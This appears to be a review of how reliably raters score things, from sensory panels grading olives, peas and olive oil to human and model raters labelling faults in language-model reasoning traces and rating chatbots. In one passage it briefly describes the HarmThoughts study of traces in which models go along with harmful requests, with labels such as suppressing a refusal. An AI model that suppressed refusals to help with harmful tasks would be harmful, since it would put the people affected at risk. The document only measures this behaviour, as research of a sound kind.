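Level is the rater's mean minus the panel's. The slopes sum to zero in the equation, but the table follows Kuznetsova and Brockhoff in reporting them so that they average 1. From trace 1 to trace 4, the panel's mean rises by 4 points, A's by 6, and B's and C's by 3 each. Disagreement and repeat error are both standard deviations in points. F compares the variation between a rater's averages for the four traces with the variation between repeats, and must exceed about 6.6 here to be significant at the 5% level.

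Rater B's slope and order are unremarkable, but B's two scores for a trace are always 2 points apart, so the data don't establish that B can tell the traces apart. B needs practice in scoring consistently. Rater C tells the traces apart and scores them consistently, but needs to discuss traces 2 and 3. C may be wrong, or may have noticed a fault in trace 3 that A and B missed. The model compares raters only with one another, so it can't be used to determine which.

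Rater A's disagreement looks surprisingly high, given that A orders the traces as B does, because the panel mean includes C's scores, which pull it away from A. Including C's scores also makes C look more typical than C is. C's correlation with the mean of all three raters is 0.71, but with the mean of A and B it is only 0.45. Sipos and colleagues criticize the international guideline for comparing each panelist with an average that includes the panelist's own scores. The distortion shrinks as the panel grows.

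Tasters on real panels often use the scale differently. *Taking individual scaling differences into account by analyzing profile data* (Brockhoff, Schlich and Skovgaard, 2015) applied the mixed assessor model to 8,619 attributes from 369 sets of sensory data and found significant differences in scale use for 45% of them. The model detected differences between products for 66% of the attributes, compared with 60% for the traditional analysis, because it does not count differences in scale use as disagreement.

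Some of those extra detections may be false. *Critical evaluation of assessor difference correction approaches in sensory analysis* (Smilde and Næs, 2023) shows that the model can overstate the significance of product differences when some raters are more consistent than others, which is true of most real panels and of the table above. For the methods it compares, the paper recommends shuffling the data many times to see how large an effect arises by chance, instead of relying on the standard formula.

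A rater may use a narrow range of scores because they can't perceive the differences, not just out of habit. For example, a rater who spreads scores widely for clarity but not for rigor may be unable to perceive differences in rigor, in which case stretching their rigor scores would mostly magnify noise. *Multiplicative decomposition of the scaling effect in the Mixed Assessor Model* therefore splits each slope into a rater's general tendency and a part specific to the attribute. Other researchers, including Ariakpomu (2025), analyze panels with the many-facet Rasch model, which is explained in the section on language models as raters.

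### Two panels under inspection

Only 20% of the papers in a review cited by Sipos and colleagues used any tool to measure panel performance. Two studies that did measure it show how much a panel's results can vary from one attribute to the next.

For *Sensory variation of landrace peas (Pisum sativum L.)*, Westling, Leino and colleagues (2024) trained 12 students for 20 hours to describe traditional Swedish peas. The panel scored 20 attributes of smell and taste in two evaluations, each with three different varieties. The researchers excluded one panelist, whose repeatability was unsatisfactory in both evaluations. The others distinguished the peas on every attribute in the first evaluation and on all but spicy taste in the second. Repeatability was poor for nutty taste in the first evaluation and for fermented odor in the second.

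The panel may have failed on spicy taste because the peas in the second evaluation differed little in spiciness. The varieties that stood out as spicy were both in the first. Some of the good results may also be due to the peas rather than the panel. Panelists' repeated scores for cacao taste were much closer together in the second evaluation than in the first, but the peas that tasted of cacao were again in the first. Panelists who all score an absent flavor near zero will look very consistent. To test the panel itself, the researchers would have needed samples that they knew differed in spiciness and cacao taste.

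Westling and colleagues also kept "corn" as an attribute. Panelists agreed that it was imprecise, but felt that it captured something that "buttery" and "nutty" did not.

The other panel had more experience and a harder job. López-López, Sánchez-Gómez and colleagues (2019), in *Panel and Panelist Performance in the Sensory Evaluation of Black Ripe Olives*, had 14 staff members of a Spanish food research institute score eight olive samples on 33 attributes, in three sessions. Analysis of variance gave these results:

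| Source of variation | Attributes with a significant effect, out of 33 |
|---|---|
| Sample | 12 |
| Panelist | 33 |
| Session | 0 |
| Sample × panelist | 25 |

On every attribute, some panelists scored higher overall than others, which is common and which the analysis can correct for. The 25 interactions are more serious. López-López and colleagues found that some came from panelists who ranked the samples differently and others from panelists who used more or less of the scale, but they did not use the mixed assessor model to separate the two causes.

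The panel told the samples apart on 12 attributes, including all six that describe appearance, such as the redness of the flesh, and three of the seven for texture. Of the 20 for smell, taste and flavor, only vinegary, fishy and salty reached significance, and with 33 tests one or two would do so by chance. Panelists may find color easier to judge than flavor. Black olives also may not taste of much, since producers soak them repeatedly during processing. The panel hardly noticed several of the attributes.

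López-López and colleagues name green skin, vinegar, bitterness, and natural fruity or floral aroma as the attributes that were hard to evaluate. Green skin is a strange choice, because the panel told the samples apart best on it and agreed on it most. The difficulty came largely from one panelist, who scored some samples much higher on it than the other panelists did. Bitterness is a better example, because the samples did not differ significantly on it and panelists shifted their scoring between sessions.

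López-López and colleagues judged that three of the 14 panelists could not tell the samples apart, and suggested retraining them or, if that failed, removing them. All 14 had long experience evaluating olives, though mostly green ones.

### When a panel decides a legal grade

Olive oil can legally be labeled "extra virgin" only if it passes chemical tests and a tasting scored by a panel. The International Olive Council's *Method for the organoleptic assessment of virgin olive oil* (2024) sets out the current rules for the tasting.

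Each test needs 8 to 12 tasters. They work in silence in separate booths, with the oil at 28 °C, and taste no more than four samples in a session. Each taster marks the strength of every defect, such as rancid or musty, and of three positive attributes (fruity, bitter and pungent) on a 10 cm line. The panel leader takes the median for each attribute, and the defect with the highest median counts for the grade:

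| Grade | Median of the strongest defect | Median for fruity |
|---|---|---|
| Extra virgin | 0.0 | Above 0.0 |
| Virgin | Above 0.0, up to 3.5 | Above 0.0 |

Oils that fail both sets of limits get a lower grade. The median is a sensible choice because one extreme score can't move it far. But for extra virgin oil the limit is zero, so the result depends on how many tasters notice a defect, not on how strong they find it. Suppose three of eight tasters score an oil 1.4, 1.8 and 2.5 for rancidity and the other five score it 0. The median is 0.0, and the oil can be extra virgin. If one more taster had given it 1.0, the median would be 0.5 and the oil would be virgin at best.

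To guard against such cases, the council requires the panel leader to repeat the tasting if the robust coefficient of variation, which measures how spread out the tasters' scores are relative to the median, exceeds 20% for the deciding attributes. Four zeros and four scores between 1.0 and 2.5 would be far over that limit.

Tasters also have to agree on what to call each defect. If three of eight call an oil rancid, three call it musty and two find nothing wrong, the median score for each defect is 0.0. Under the rule as written, the oil could be extra virgin even though six tasters noticed a defect. Ratings of reasoning could miss a bad step in the same way if some raters called it "unjustified" and others called it "unclear".

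The rules mostly protect the tasters' independence. The panel leader must not suggest an opinion about the sample. However, a leader who finds an anomaly in a taster's sheet invites the taster to revise it and, if necessary, taste again. This can correct recording errors, but the taster may also take it as a hint to move closer to the other tasters' answers.

European law has relied on this method since 1991, and people in the trade have long argued about whether different panels would grade the same oil alike. Barbieri, Brkić Bubola and colleagues (2020), in *Alignment and Proficiency of Virgin Olive Oil Sensory Panels*, tested this with six panels from six countries and 334 commercial oils. They counted an oil as classified if at least four panels agreed on its grade and the panels agreed sufficiently on its main attributes. On the first attempt, 289 oils (87%) met this standard. After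 the panels received reference samples and tasted the other 45 again, the total rose to 329 (98.5%).

The 87% is the better guide to ordinary practice, where an oil doesn't usually get a second tasting by six panels with fresh reference samples. But it doesn't mean that two panels will agree 87% of the time. If each panel independently gave 80% of oils the right grade, at least four of the six would be right on about 90% of oils, but any two panels would agree on only about two-thirds. The two-thirds figure is closer to what a producer faces when a single panel grades the oil.

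Barbieri and colleagues also describe a less favorable study, in which nine panels tasted 16 commercial oils. The researchers who ran it concluded that the method works for exceptionally good oils but not for common ones. Barbieri and colleagues disagree, and their sample is much larger. Still, two of the oils that their panels could not classify even after a second tasting were on the border between virgin and lampante, the grade unfit for sale as food without refining. Both studies suggest that panels are least reliable near the limits between grades, where producers are most likely to dispute the result. Panels can compare their grading with that of other panels through schemes such as the one run by AOCS, a society of oil chemists, which sends out four oils a quarter.

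## Repeated labelling: how far raters agree about faults in reasoning

Researchers who collect labels for reasoning traces need the raters to find the faulty steps, so they can rarely check whether a rater is right. They can, however, give the same traces to several raters and compare the labels. Raters in such studies usually agree on whether the answer is right. They agree less on whether the reasoning contains a fault, and often poorly on where the fault is or what kind it is.

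### From the answer to the step

*The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026) examines 237 solutions to 79 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very hard questions. Three leading models wrote the solutions in numbered steps, and the researchers planted no errors. For each solution, they wanted to know whether the final answer was correct and which step contained the first error.

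For a pilot, the lead author prepared nine worked examples and a training video, and six raters then independently labeled 18 other traces. In the main study, physicists labeled 174 of the 237 traces. Two language models separately labeled all 237 in a kind of debate, in which Claude Opus 4.8 proposed labels, GPT-5.5 objected, and Claude gave a final verdict after further exchanges.

| Question | Agreement among six raters (pilot) | Agreement between physicists and models (main study) | Approximate kappa (main study) |
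|---|---|---|---|
| Is the final answer correct? | 93.0% | 95.6% | 0.90 |
| Does the trace contain an error? | 85.9% | 79.3% | 0.58 |
| Which step has the first error? | 43.4% | 51.4% | 0.43 |

The kappas are estimates. In the final labels, 65% of answers are correct and 45% of traces contain an error. If the physicists and the models both used the labels at about those rates, chance agreement would be 54% on the answer and 50% on the presence of an error. For the step, Yeadon and colleagues put chance agreement at 15.1%.

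Going by the raw percentages, the main difficulty is finding the right step, but kappa falls most between the first question and the second, so much of the difficulty starts with noticing that anything is wrong. The main study's figures for the step are also inflated because they leave out traces where only one side found an error.

Some disagreements about the step are minor. In the pilot, agreement rose from 43.4% to 64.3% when labels one step apart counted as the same, so more than a third of the mismatches were between neighboring steps. If a trace sets up a wrong equation in step 4 and uses it in step 5, two raters can find the same mistake and still give different step numbers.

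The raters also argued about exploration, where a model tries an approach, finds that it doesn't work and moves on. After the pilot, Yeadon and colleagues decided to count false claims made while trying an approach as errors, but not the decision to abandon it.

The pilot had also asked raters to label the coherence of each trace and the type of error. One verdict accounted for 92.2% of the 103 coherence judgments. Two raters who each gave that verdict 92.2% of the time, but at random, would agree at least 85% of the time. For the type of error, 74.5% of 98 judgments fell into just two categories. Yeadon and colleagues dropped both labels because they carried so little information. A developer who asked only for coherence would have learned almost nothing about these traces, though the raters may not be to blame, since leading models tend to write coherently even when they are wrong.

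### Mathematicians grading proofs

Professional mathematicians show a similar pattern. Schmitt, Bérczi and colleagues (2025), in *IMProofBench*, built a benchmark of research-level problems, and the author of each problem grades the models' proofs. To check the grading, they had several mathematicians independently grade answers to 43 questions, which gave 144 pairs of judgments:

| Achievement | Agreement | Error | Agreement |
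|---|---|---|---|
| Correct end result | 93.7% | Hallucinated facts | 74.4% |
| Understood the problem | 81.5% | Conceptual error | 74.0% |
| Useful progress | 75.9% | Calculation error | 70.4% |
| Mathematical insight | 68.9% | Incorrect logic | 66.7% |

The mathematicians also scored overall progress from 0 to 3. Schmitt and colleagues describe agreement on this score as high, at about 90%, but they count two scores as agreeing if they are within one point of each other. Two graders picking scores at random would agree by this measure 62.5% of the time. The mathematicians gave exactly the same score in 56.2% of pairs.

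The percentages for the error labels also overstate how well the graders agreed, because some agreement would occur by chance. If incorrect logic is a yes-or-no label that both graders use equally often, 66.7% agreement corresponds to a kappa of at most 0.33. Chance agreement is higher for rarer faults. Graders found fundamental misunderstandings in 10% of the models' solutions across the benchmark. At that rate, chance agreement would be 82%, which is more than the 74.0% in the table. The solutions in the reliability check may have contained more such errors, so the graders didn't necessarily do worse than chance, but 74% is still weak evidence of agreement.

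Schmitt and colleagues attribute the low agreement to subjectivity, since mathematicians may differ about what is insightful. That is plausible for insight, but not for calculation errors, where agreement was almost as low. More likely, one grader checked the calculation and the other didn't. The researchers also found that second graders sometimes marked a solution wrong because they didn't know that a result it cited exists. The author of a problem usually knows the area better than the second grader, so agreement between two equally expert graders might be higher.

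These causes of disagreement need different remedies. A better definition may help when raters give the same fault different names, but even a perfect definition won't make them agree when one of them overlooks the fault.

### A category that people could apply and a model could not

Low agreement can mean that a category is too vague for anyone to apply consistently, or that one rater applies it differently from everyone else. In *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason*, Beesetty (2026) separated these explanations by adding a second group of people.

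Twelve models attempted grade-school math problems in eleven languages, and a model judge, Claude Sonnet 5, classified their failures. The main category was "compositional collapse", in which a model identifies a required part of the problem but later drops or misapplies it. Suppose a tap runs at 10 liters a minute for five minutes and then at 4 liters a minute for another five. A model that mentions the change in rate but still uses 10 liters a minute for all ten minutes shows compositional collapse, unlike one that misses the change entirely.

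Native speakers, one for each language, judged 179 of the traces. Kappa between them and the model judge was 0.932 on whether the answer was correct. For the 142 traces whose answers they considered wrong, the native speakers also said whether the model had noticed a key detail and then dropped or misused it:

| | People: collapse | People: no collapse | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model judge: collapse | 38 | 56 | 94 |
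| Model judge: no collapse | 14 | 34 | 48 |
| Total | 52 | 90 | 142 |

They agreed with the model judge on 72 of the 142 traces, or 50.7%. Chance agreement is 45.7%, so kappa is 0.093.

A second group of native speakers then labeled the same 142 traces without seeing the earlier labels. On the 121 traces where they gave a definite answer, their kappa with the first group was 0.659. Neither group's kappa with the model judge exceeded 0.094. This suggests that people could apply the category fairly consistently and that the model judge was the outlier. If the 21 traces that the second group marked "unclear" are counted as collapse, kappa between the two groups falls to 0.467, still far above either group's agreement with the judge.

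The model judge had received different instructions from the people, in four ways:

- Its definition covered details that a model "noticed or invented", while the people's covered only details it noticed.
- It had to look for evidence of several kinds of failure in every trace, while the people answered one yes-or-no question about answers they considered wrong.
- It had no example of the category, while the people had one.
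- It was told to judge the trace against the reference answer.

Beesetty then gave the same model the people's instructions word for word. On the 106 traces where the model and both groups gave a definite answer, its kappa with the second group was 0.636, up from 0.147 with the old instructions. Its kappa with the first group was 0.537. Its kappa with its own earlier labels was only 0.197, so changing the instructions mattered more than using the same model. The new instructions removed all four differences at once, so the experiment can't show which of them had lowered agreement.

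This is unusually direct evidence that instructions can cause disagreement, because the traces and the model stayed the same. But it covers only one category and eight types of grade-school problem. Both groups also saw the same example, so they may have shared a narrow reading of the category that other people wouldn't arrive at.

### Forcing a trace into one category

Raters also disagree when a trace fits several categories and they have to choose one. In Beesetty's data, half of all failures showed evidence of more than one kind of fault. Nearly all of these combined compositional collapse with "reasoning drift", in which early steps are correct and a later error spreads through the rest. A trace that mentions the change in the tap's flow and then doesn't use it fits both descriptions.

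The software tested for collapse first and assigned each failure to the first category that matched, so collapse was the most common label in all twelve models. When Beesetty tested for drift first, drift became the most common in eleven of them. Across the possible orders, the share of failures classified as collapse ranged from 26.4% to 76.4%. Human raters who have to choose one label may follow a similar order without knowing it, and two raters with different orders will disagree even if they notice the same faults.

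One remedy is to ask about each feature separately. In *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?*, Ozeki, Ando and colleagues (2026) had two raters classify the style of 34 traces from each of two related models as formal logic, everyday reasoning, mixed or undetermined. Agreement between the raters (kappa) was 0.29 for the model trained to reason at length and 0.15 for the other.

In one trace, the model had to decide whether "You ought to recycle the plastic bottle" implies "You ought to recycle the plastic bottle or incinerate it at home". It mentioned the rule that "P" implies "P or Q", but rejected the conclusion because nobody would take the first sentence as permission to burn plastic. One rater labelled this everyday reasoning and the other labelled it mixed.

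The raters had also noted separately whether each trace explicitly used logical language, appealed to everyday interpretation, or expressed uncertainty. Ozeki and colleagues rebuilt the overall label from these yes-or-no notes. Kappa rose to 0.48 for the first model but only to 0.19 for the second. The raters seem to have seen much the same things in the first model's traces and combined them differently, whereas they disagreed about what the second model's traces contained. With 34 traces per model, each kappa is uncertain by about 0.2 in either direction, so the rise is suggestive at best. The method resembles what the mushroom panel did when it replaced "musty" with ten narrower attributes.

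### Why some labeling schemes reach high agreement

Four other groups of researchers report much better agreement on labels within traces.

In *GRACE*, Pham, Le and Luu (2026) asked raters whether each step of a trace is faithful to a source text that the model was given. A step is faithful if every claim in it appears in the text or follows logically from it. Raters also sorted the unfaithful steps into categories, such as contradicting the text or attaching a fact to the wrong person.

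The traces in *CodeTracer* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2026) are records of AI agents that write and run code. For each failed run, raters looked for the earliest decision that led to the failure.

*ReasoningFlow* (Lee, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) labels the role of each step, such as planning, reasoning or restating, and the links between steps. *HarmThoughts* (Kakkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies traces in which models go along with harmful requests. Its raters gave each sentence one of 16 labels, such as suppressing a refusal or breaking a harmful task into parts.

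| Study | Label | Agreement beyond chance | Raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pham and colleagues | Faithfulness of a step | 0.82 | Four trained raters, in pairs |
| Pham and colleagues | Category of error | 0.75 | The same |
| Li and colleagues | Decision that led to failure | 0.73 | The researchers |
| Lee and colleagues | Role of a step | 0.89 | Four of the researchers |
| Lee and colleagues | Links between steps | 0.92 | The same |
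| Kakkar and colleagues | Behavior in a sentence | 0.74 and 0.80 | Two groups of four screened raters |

The figures are kappas, except that Lee and colleagues use Krippendorff's alpha. Both measures correct for chance agreement, which matters a great deal for Lee and colleagues' results on links between steps. Their raters considered 122,630 pairs of steps, most of which have no link, so even careless raters would have agreed on nearly all of them.

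The two highest figures in the table provide little evidence about whether raters agree on faults. A rater can see that "Let me check this another way" is planning without knowing whether the argument is sound. Lee and colleagues used a model judge to determine which reasoning steps were logically correct. The labels from Kakkar and colleagues also describe behavior, though some require more judgment. For example, "This activity is illegal" counts as acknowledging a risk if a refusal follows, and as an empty disclaimer if harmful instructions follow.

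The other two studies do concern faults, and in both the raters had something to check against. A rater can judge whether a step is faithful by looking up its claim in the source text, without needing to know whether the claim is true. These raters therefore avoided the problem faced by the mathematicians who hadn't heard of a cited result.

The study by Li and colleagues is the most useful comparison for the physics traces, because raters in both studies looked for the first mistake. The raters who labeled code knew that the run had failed, had a correct solution, and could run the code themselves. They worked backward step by step from the failing test to find the decision that had caused the problem. A physics derivation has no failing test to start from, and if its answer is correct, raters have no sign that it contains an error.

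Yeadon and colleagues chose not to ask which step was most responsible for a wrong answer, because they expected raters to be less reliable on questions about cause. But the raters of code answered such a question and agreed well. Raters may find it easier to agree on a cause than on the first false statement when they can trace an effect back through recorded evidence.

Agreement probably also depends on who does the labelling. In two of the four studies, the raters were researchers on the project. They had discussed the borderline cases and knew what each definition was meant to cover, so their agreement doesn't show that a newcomer could apply the written definitions. Kakkar and colleagues recruited raters, but kept only the 8 of 12 candidates who scored above 60% on a test of telling similar labels apart.

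Their choice of sentences may also have raised agreement. They developed the 16 labels by studying 691 sentences from 13 traces. One group of raters labeled 359 sentences from 7 traces, and the other labeled 332 sentences from 6 other traces. These add up to the same totals, so the raters appear to have labeled the same sentences that the labels were designed to fit. Agreement on new traces could be lower.

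Pham and colleagues chose traces on which three model judges had disagreed, which should have made the raters' task harder. Other parts of the selection should have made it easier. They had already removed questions that couldn't be answered from the source text alone, including 65% of one set of exam questions, and each pair of raters first decided which traces were suitable. Between 29% and 49% of steps were unfaithful, depending on the source of the questions. With faults that common, kappa will be higher than the same raters would reach where faults are rare.

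Researchers normally calculate agreement from the labels that raters gave independently, so settling disagreements afterward doesn't explain the high figures. But it can make a finished dataset look more certain than it is. In the physics study, the lead author settled the labels of 42 of the 237 traces. These included 16 of the 24 traces that had a correct answer but an error in the reasoning, which are the traces that most need a careful reader.

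The studies differ in nearly every respect, so it is hard to tell how much each of these factors contributes. The evidence is strongest for clear instructions, because Beesetty's experiment kept the model and traces the same. Having evidence to check against seems the next most likely factor, since raters did much better with failed code than with physics.

Narrow definitions of error can miss faults in reasoning. Yeadon and colleagues, for example, do not count a gap in an argument as an error in itself. By their rules, the trace about 97 in the first section contains an error because its fourth sentence is false. If the model had left out that sentence and gone straight to "Therefore 97 is prime", every statement in the trace would be true and raters would have no error to label, even though the argument would still skip the test for 7. Raters can agree more easily about false statements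 than about missing support, but rigor requires avoiding both.

### When raters agree and are wrong

Raters who only judge whether a proof is correct don't need to name or locate a fault. In *The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025), 13 people graded 5,062 proofs that language models had written for competition problems. The graders had competed at the International Mathematical Olympiad or reached the last stages of selection for it. They had written guidelines on which omissions were acceptable, and they could decline to grade a proof that was beyond them.

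About 10% of the proofs had two graders, who agreed on 90.4% of them. Since 43% of the proofs in the corpus were correct, chance agreement is about 51% and kappa is about 0.80. That is much higher agreement than the physicists and the models reached on whether a trace contained an error. Competition problems are probably easier to check than the hardest physics questions, and the graders had more practice and clearer rules on omissions.

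Dekoninck and colleagues use this result to estimate how often a single grader is wrong. If each grader is wrong with probability p, and they make their mistakes independently, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

0.904 = (1 − p)² + p²

This gives p = 5%. But the mistakes were not spread evenly. Most disagreements arose because one grader had overlooked an error. If graders made no other kind of mistake, each would miss about 9% of the flawed proofs.

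The assumption of independence is a bigger problem. Two people with similar training are likely to miss the same subtle errors. Suppose 6 of every 100 proofs contain an error that both graders always miss, and the graders make independent mistakes on the other 94. If each grader was wrong on about 5.4% of those 94, they would still agree on 90.4% of all proofs. Each would then be wrong on about 11 proofs in 100, more than twice the estimate, and we couldn't tell this from the agreement rate.

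After the first several hundred proofs, the graders also saw a summary by a language model, o4-mini, that pointed out possible gaps. They said it made them faster and more accurate. If both graders of a proof saw the same summary, they were more likely to notice the same problems, and perhaps to check the same parts less carefully. Dekoninck and colleagues found that the summaries didn't bring the graders' verdicts significantly closer to o4-mini's own, but this doesn't show whether the summaries brought the graders closer to each other.

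A faulty answer key can mislead raters in the same way. Yeadon and colleagues closely examined 99 physics questions and found that 16 of the reference answers were incorrect or physically impossible. Beesetty found a question that had been damaged in translation. It asked for the percentage of puppies with spots, but the Chinese and Bengali versions had lost the words saying that 702 of the puppies were spotted. The reference answer was still 89%, although the correct answer to the translated question was 11%.

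Models that gave 11% as their answer had solved the problem as written. The original model judge, instructed to go by the reference answer, labeled 27 of 32 traces on the damaged problems as compositional collapse. The two groups of native speakers applied that label to only 4 and 8. If the speakers had relied on the reference answer as heavily as the judge did, agreement would have been higher but their labels would have been worse.

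## Correlation studies: whether ratings of different qualities measure different things

A developer who collects separate scores for rigor, honesty and clarity usually plans to use them separately, which makes sense only if the scores carry different information. Researchers mostly test this by measuring how strongly the scores correlate. But a high correlation alone can't show whether raters let a general impression influence every score (the halo effect) or the qualities really do occur together.

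### Comparing raters and attributes in one table

A second rater makes the correlations much easier to interpret. Suppose two people score the same traces for rigor and clarity. An analyst can then correlate one quality across the two raters, both qualities within one rater, and one rater's rigor scores with the other's clarity scores. Here are invented results for two pairs of raters:

| Scores compared | Raters A and B | Raters C and D |
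|---|---|---|
| Same quality, different raters | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| Different qualities, same rater | 0.42 | 0.70 |
| Different qualities, different raters | 0.42 | 0.24 |

For A and B, rigor and clarity correlate at 0.42 whether the scores come from one person or from two, so neither rater's personal impression is causing the correlation. A's rigor scores also correlate more strongly with B's rigor scores than with A's own clarity scores, as expected if rigor and clarity are two real but correlated qualities. Noise weakens all of these correlations. Dividing 0.42 by 0.70 corrects for it and gives a correlation of 0.60 between the qualities themselves.

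C's rigor scores correlate much more strongly with C's clarity scores than with D's rigor scores, which is the pattern that indicates a halo effect. This would happen if 40% of the variance in each score came from the named quality, 46% from the rater's own general impression of the trace and 14% from noise. With the impressions and noise removed, rigor and clarity still correlate at 0.60 (0.24 divided by 0.40). Averaging scores from many raters like C and D would make the two qualities easier to tell apart, because the raters' personal impressions would cancel out.

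The comparison can't detect halo that raters share. Suppose rigor and clarity correlate at only 0.20, but A and B both prefer long traces. Suppose also that length is unrelated to either quality, and that length and the named quality each account for 35% of the variance in every score. The correlations between A's and B's scores are then 0.35 + 0.35 = 0.70 for the same quality and 0.20 × 0.35 + 0.35 = 0.42 for different ones, the same figures as in the table. A researcher has to measure length or change it to find the shared preference.

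### What factor analysis adds

Thirty attributes have 435 correlations between them, too many to inspect one by one. Factor analysis summarizes them by assuming that a few unobserved variables, called factors, produce the correlations:

score = loading × factor + a part unique to the item

An item is one question that raters answer, and its loading is how strongly it depends on the factor. With several factors, the formula has one such term for each. In exploratory factor analysis, the data determine how the items group. In confirmatory factor analysis, the researcher decides beforehand which items belong to which factor, and software estimates how strongly the factors correlate after removing the parts unique to each item.

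That estimate includes a correction for noise, similar to the division of 0.42 by 0.70 above, so it can exceed 1, which no real correlation can. This tends to happen when items the researcher assigned to different factors correlate as strongly as items assigned to the same one.

A single rater's scores remain ambiguous even after factor analysis, because one factor behind every item could reflect either a halo effect or a tendency for models good at one thing to be good at the rest.

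### When reasoning and results look the same

In *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) used factor analysis to choose the questions for HUMAINE, a large study of how people rate chatbots. Their pilot had 514 participants, representative of the US population by age, sex, ethnicity and politics. Each participant used a different model for each of six everyday tasks, such as planning a week of meals or a trip around Europe. They rated their experience on 30 items, including accuracy, clarity, transparency and tone.

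The researchers expected five factors: task effectiveness, communication quality, reasoning and understanding, adaptiveness, and trust and safety. Their confirmatory analysis found a correlation of 1.006 between task effectiveness and reasoning, so the ratings provide no evidence that participants judged a model's reasoning separately from its effectiveness at the task.

Exploratory analysis did not produce a clear alternative. Versions with three and five factors gave impossible results, in which the factors explained more than 100% of an item's variance. A four-factor version was more stable, and Petrova and colleagues chose four dimensions to balance the data with conceptual detail. They report that adaptiveness had merged with task effectiveness and reasoning, but they still put it in a separate dimension with conversational flow.

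The values of Cronbach's alpha cited in support of the four dimensions range from 0.893 to 0.969. Alpha is essentially the Spearman-Brown formula with items in place of raters. For the eight items on task performance and reasoning, an alpha of 0.969 implies an average correlation between items of about 0.80. That is desirable if the eight items are supposed to measure one thing. But participants would produce the same figure if they decided how much they liked a conversation and then gave roughly that answer to all eight items.

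The pilot can't show which of these happened, because participants rated only their own conversations. The researchers also adjusted the ratings to represent the US population. They don't say whether the factor analysis used the individual ratings or the adjusted estimates, which would contain less noise and so correlate more strongly.

Even excellent raters might have found these two qualities hard to separate, because good reasoning and good results usually occur together. Of the 237 physics traces that Yeadon and colleagues labeled, about 154 had a correct answer, and only 24 of those contained an error. The totals imply that every trace with a wrong answer also contained an error. If a rater judged all of these traces perfectly, the correlation between "the answer is correct" and "the reasoning has no error" would therefore be about 0.81, which is high but clearly below 1.

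All three authors work for Prolific, the company that recruited the participants and supplies raters to other researchers. Prolific has an interest in showing that human ratings are informative, so it had little to gain from finding that participants make few fine distinctions.

### Ties on trust

The main HUMAINE study had 23,404 participants in the US and UK and compared 28 models. Each participant chose a topic and sent the same messages to two unnamed models at once. After at least three turns, they picked a winner or declared a tie on each of the four dimensions and overall.

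Raters declared a tie in 10% of comparisons on overall preference, but in 65% on trust, ethics and safety. On task performance and reasoning, the tie rate ranged from 32% among people under 35 to 39% among those 55 and over. On communication style, it was between 17% and 20% in every age group. People were thus much more willing to pick a winner on overall preference or communication style than on task performance and reasoning.

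Petrova and colleagues suggest that the models may have become similar in safety, or that people can't easily assess safety in an open conversation. They lean toward the second explanation because such conversations don't reliably bring these qualities out. If so, many of the ties may have been correct. Two models might respond very differently to a request for help with a crime and still be equally trustworthy in a chat about football. Most conversations were requests for information, and the most common subjects were health, sports, technology and cooking.

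As with the Swedish pea panel, a real test of the raters would need answers known to differ, such as one that admits a gap in its evidence and one that hides it.

The question may also have encouraged ties by combining reliability, transparency, ethical conduct and safety. A participant who found one model more transparent and the other safer could not report both. To avoid this problem, sensory scientists want each term in a lexicon to describe one thing.

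The ties rule out a complete halo effect, in which participants copy their overall preference into every dimension. Copying would have produced ties on trust in about 10% of comparisons, but in at least 55%, participants named an overall winner and called trust a tie. Model rankings also differed between dimensions. Grok 3, for example, came second on task performance and reasoning but eighth on communication style.

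### Length and perceived factuality

PRISM, a public dataset from late 2023, can be used to look for an influence that raters share. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) reanalyzed 29,347 of its responses, which came from 21 models and were rated by 1,396 participants. For each opening prompt, participants scored up to four responses from 1 to 100. After the conversation, they rated their favorite of these on seven attributes, including whether it was factual and informative.

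Chen and colleagues measured 12 features of each response's text and checked which ones correlated with each perceived attribute. Length was the strongest correlate of perceived factuality. Participants rated their favorite response 0.09 standard deviations higher on factuality when it was one standard deviation longer relative to the alternatives. The figure was 0.16 when the researchers used the favorite's own length instead. The density of numbers and capitalized words, which they had intended as a sign of factual content, had almost no association with perceived factuality (0.01 and 0.00).

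Both associations with length are weak, and neither proves that participants were biased. The item combined "factual" and "informative", and a longer answer may well be more informative. Chen and colleagues also did not independently check whether the responses were true. Researchers need an experiment to show that style changes how factual a response seems, and some have run such experiments with assertive wording.

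Length was more clearly associated with overall ratings. Among responses to the same prompt, a response one standard deviation longer scored 5.6 points higher on the 100-point scale, after controlling for the model that wrote it and the other features. The survey in which participants said what mattered to them did not include length.

The PRISM data also show that attributes can correlate very strongly and still carry separate information. Chen and colleagues averaged participants' perceptions of each model on seven attributes. Across the 21 models, the average correlation between attributes was 0.92, so when people found a model more factual, they nearly always found it more helpful and more fluent too.

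Before the conversations, participants had said how important each attribute was to them, and the researchers used these priorities to test whether the small differences between the profiles were meaningful. Participants who gave an attribute high priority also gave relatively high ratings to models that other participants perceived as strong on it, with an average coefficient of 0.93. The average fell to −0.06 when the researchers paired each priority with the wrong attribute's profile, and to 0.29 when they kept the right pairing but removed what the seven profiles had in common.

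If all participants had responded only to general quality, the right attribute would have worked no better than the wrong one. One person's questionnaire habits can't explain the result either, because the profiles and the ratings came from different groups of participants. But the profiles average many people's views of many responses, so they show only that participants as a group separated the attributes to some extent. A single score from one participant could still mostly reflect a general impression.

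### NVIDIA's HelpSteer datasets

The chip maker NVIDIA publishes ratings that developers can use to train models. In its first two HelpSteer datasets, raters scored each response from 0 to 4 for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. The first dataset had one rater per response (*HelpSteer*, 2023). The second used about 1,000 raters, with at least three scoring each response (Wang, Dong and colleagues, *HelpSteer2*, 2024).

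| Attribute | Correlation with helpfulness, HelpSteer (November 2023) | Correlation with helpfulness, HelpSteer2 (June 2024) | Agreement at first, HelpSteer2 | Agreement in the final data, HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.47 | 0.79 |
| Coherence | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.43 |
| Complexity | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.43 |
| Verbosity | 0.26 | 0.06 | 0.34 | 0.55 |

Agreement here is a weighted kappa, which counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones. For helpfulness itself, it rose from 0.47 to 0.79.

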